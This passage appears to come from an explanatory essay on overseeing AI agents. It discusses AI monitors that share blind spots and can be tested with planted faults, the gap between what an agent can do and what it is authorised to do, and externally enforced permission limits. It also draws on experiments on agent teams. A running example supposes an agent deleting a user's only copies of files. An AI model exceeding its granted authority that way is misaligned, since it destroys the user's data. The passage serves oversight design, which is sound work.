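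A second AI system could check this more often, but if both systems come from the same model, they may miss the same problems. The overseer could plant a few known problems in the log and count how many each system reports.

### Limiting the system

Designers can also reduce how much people have to oversee by restricting what the system is able to do. Foster distinguishes what an agent *can* do from what it has *authority* to do for a given goal. An agent with access to a company's database may be able to delete it, but a request to correct one address doesn't authorise that. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

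Like standing rules, these limits need software outside the agent to enforce them. Proving that the agent will never choose a forbidden action may be impossible, because nobody can list everything it might decide to do. Foster therefore recommends a small, separate program to enforce the important limits, so that engineers only have to verify that program.

Each kind of limit makes oversight easier but also takes away something useful, as the user with the full disk would find out:

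| Limit | What it saves the overseer | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions: delete only from Downloads | Checking the rest of the disk | Large useless files elsewhere stay |
| Reversible actions: move files to a bin for 30 days | Having to notice a mistake immediately | The disk stays full for 30 days |
| Smaller tasks: one folder per request | Reviewing a long run at once | She has to choose the folders and write more requests |

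If the user is deleting files to free up space, making the deletions reversible defeats her purpose, since a file that the agent can restore still takes up space. She could pay to store the files elsewhere. Some other actions can't be made reversible at all. An agent can delay sending an email for ten minutes so that she can cancel it, but it can't undo the email once the recipient has read it.

Splitting a long task into shorter ones takes more of the user's time. If she spends five minutes giving instructions for each task, one eight-hour run takes five minutes to set up, and eight one-hour runs take 40. She also has to be there every hour. But she can find a mistake after one hour, before the agent has built seven more hours of work on it.

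Limits don't always make a system less useful. Du and colleagues gave teams of new agents no rules, written rules, or the same written rules enforced by software. The teams' programs passed 25 percent of their tests without rules, 35 percent with written rules alone and 41 percent with enforced rules. The advantage of enforced rules over written rules alone is uncertain, plausibly between about 1 and 16 percentage points.

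In another of their experiments, one rule required current test results before a team could approve certain changes to shared code. The software enforced the rule 211 times on 12 proposed changes, but 11 of the 12 changes later went through, so the rule mostly delayed work without permanently blocking it. Across the main experiment, though, teams that could make and enforce their own rules processed about 70 percent more text per run than similar teams that couldn't.

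These rules helped agents coordinate, which their users wanted anyway. A limit that protects the user from the agent is more likely to block useful work, and how much it blocks depends on how precisely it targets the harm. On the full disk, a ban on all deletions would have saved the files that existed nowhere else, but freed no space. The narrower rule against deleting the only copy of a file would also have saved them, while letting the agent delete the rest. If those files were large videos, however, the disk would still be nearly full, and the user would have to decide herself whether to delete them.
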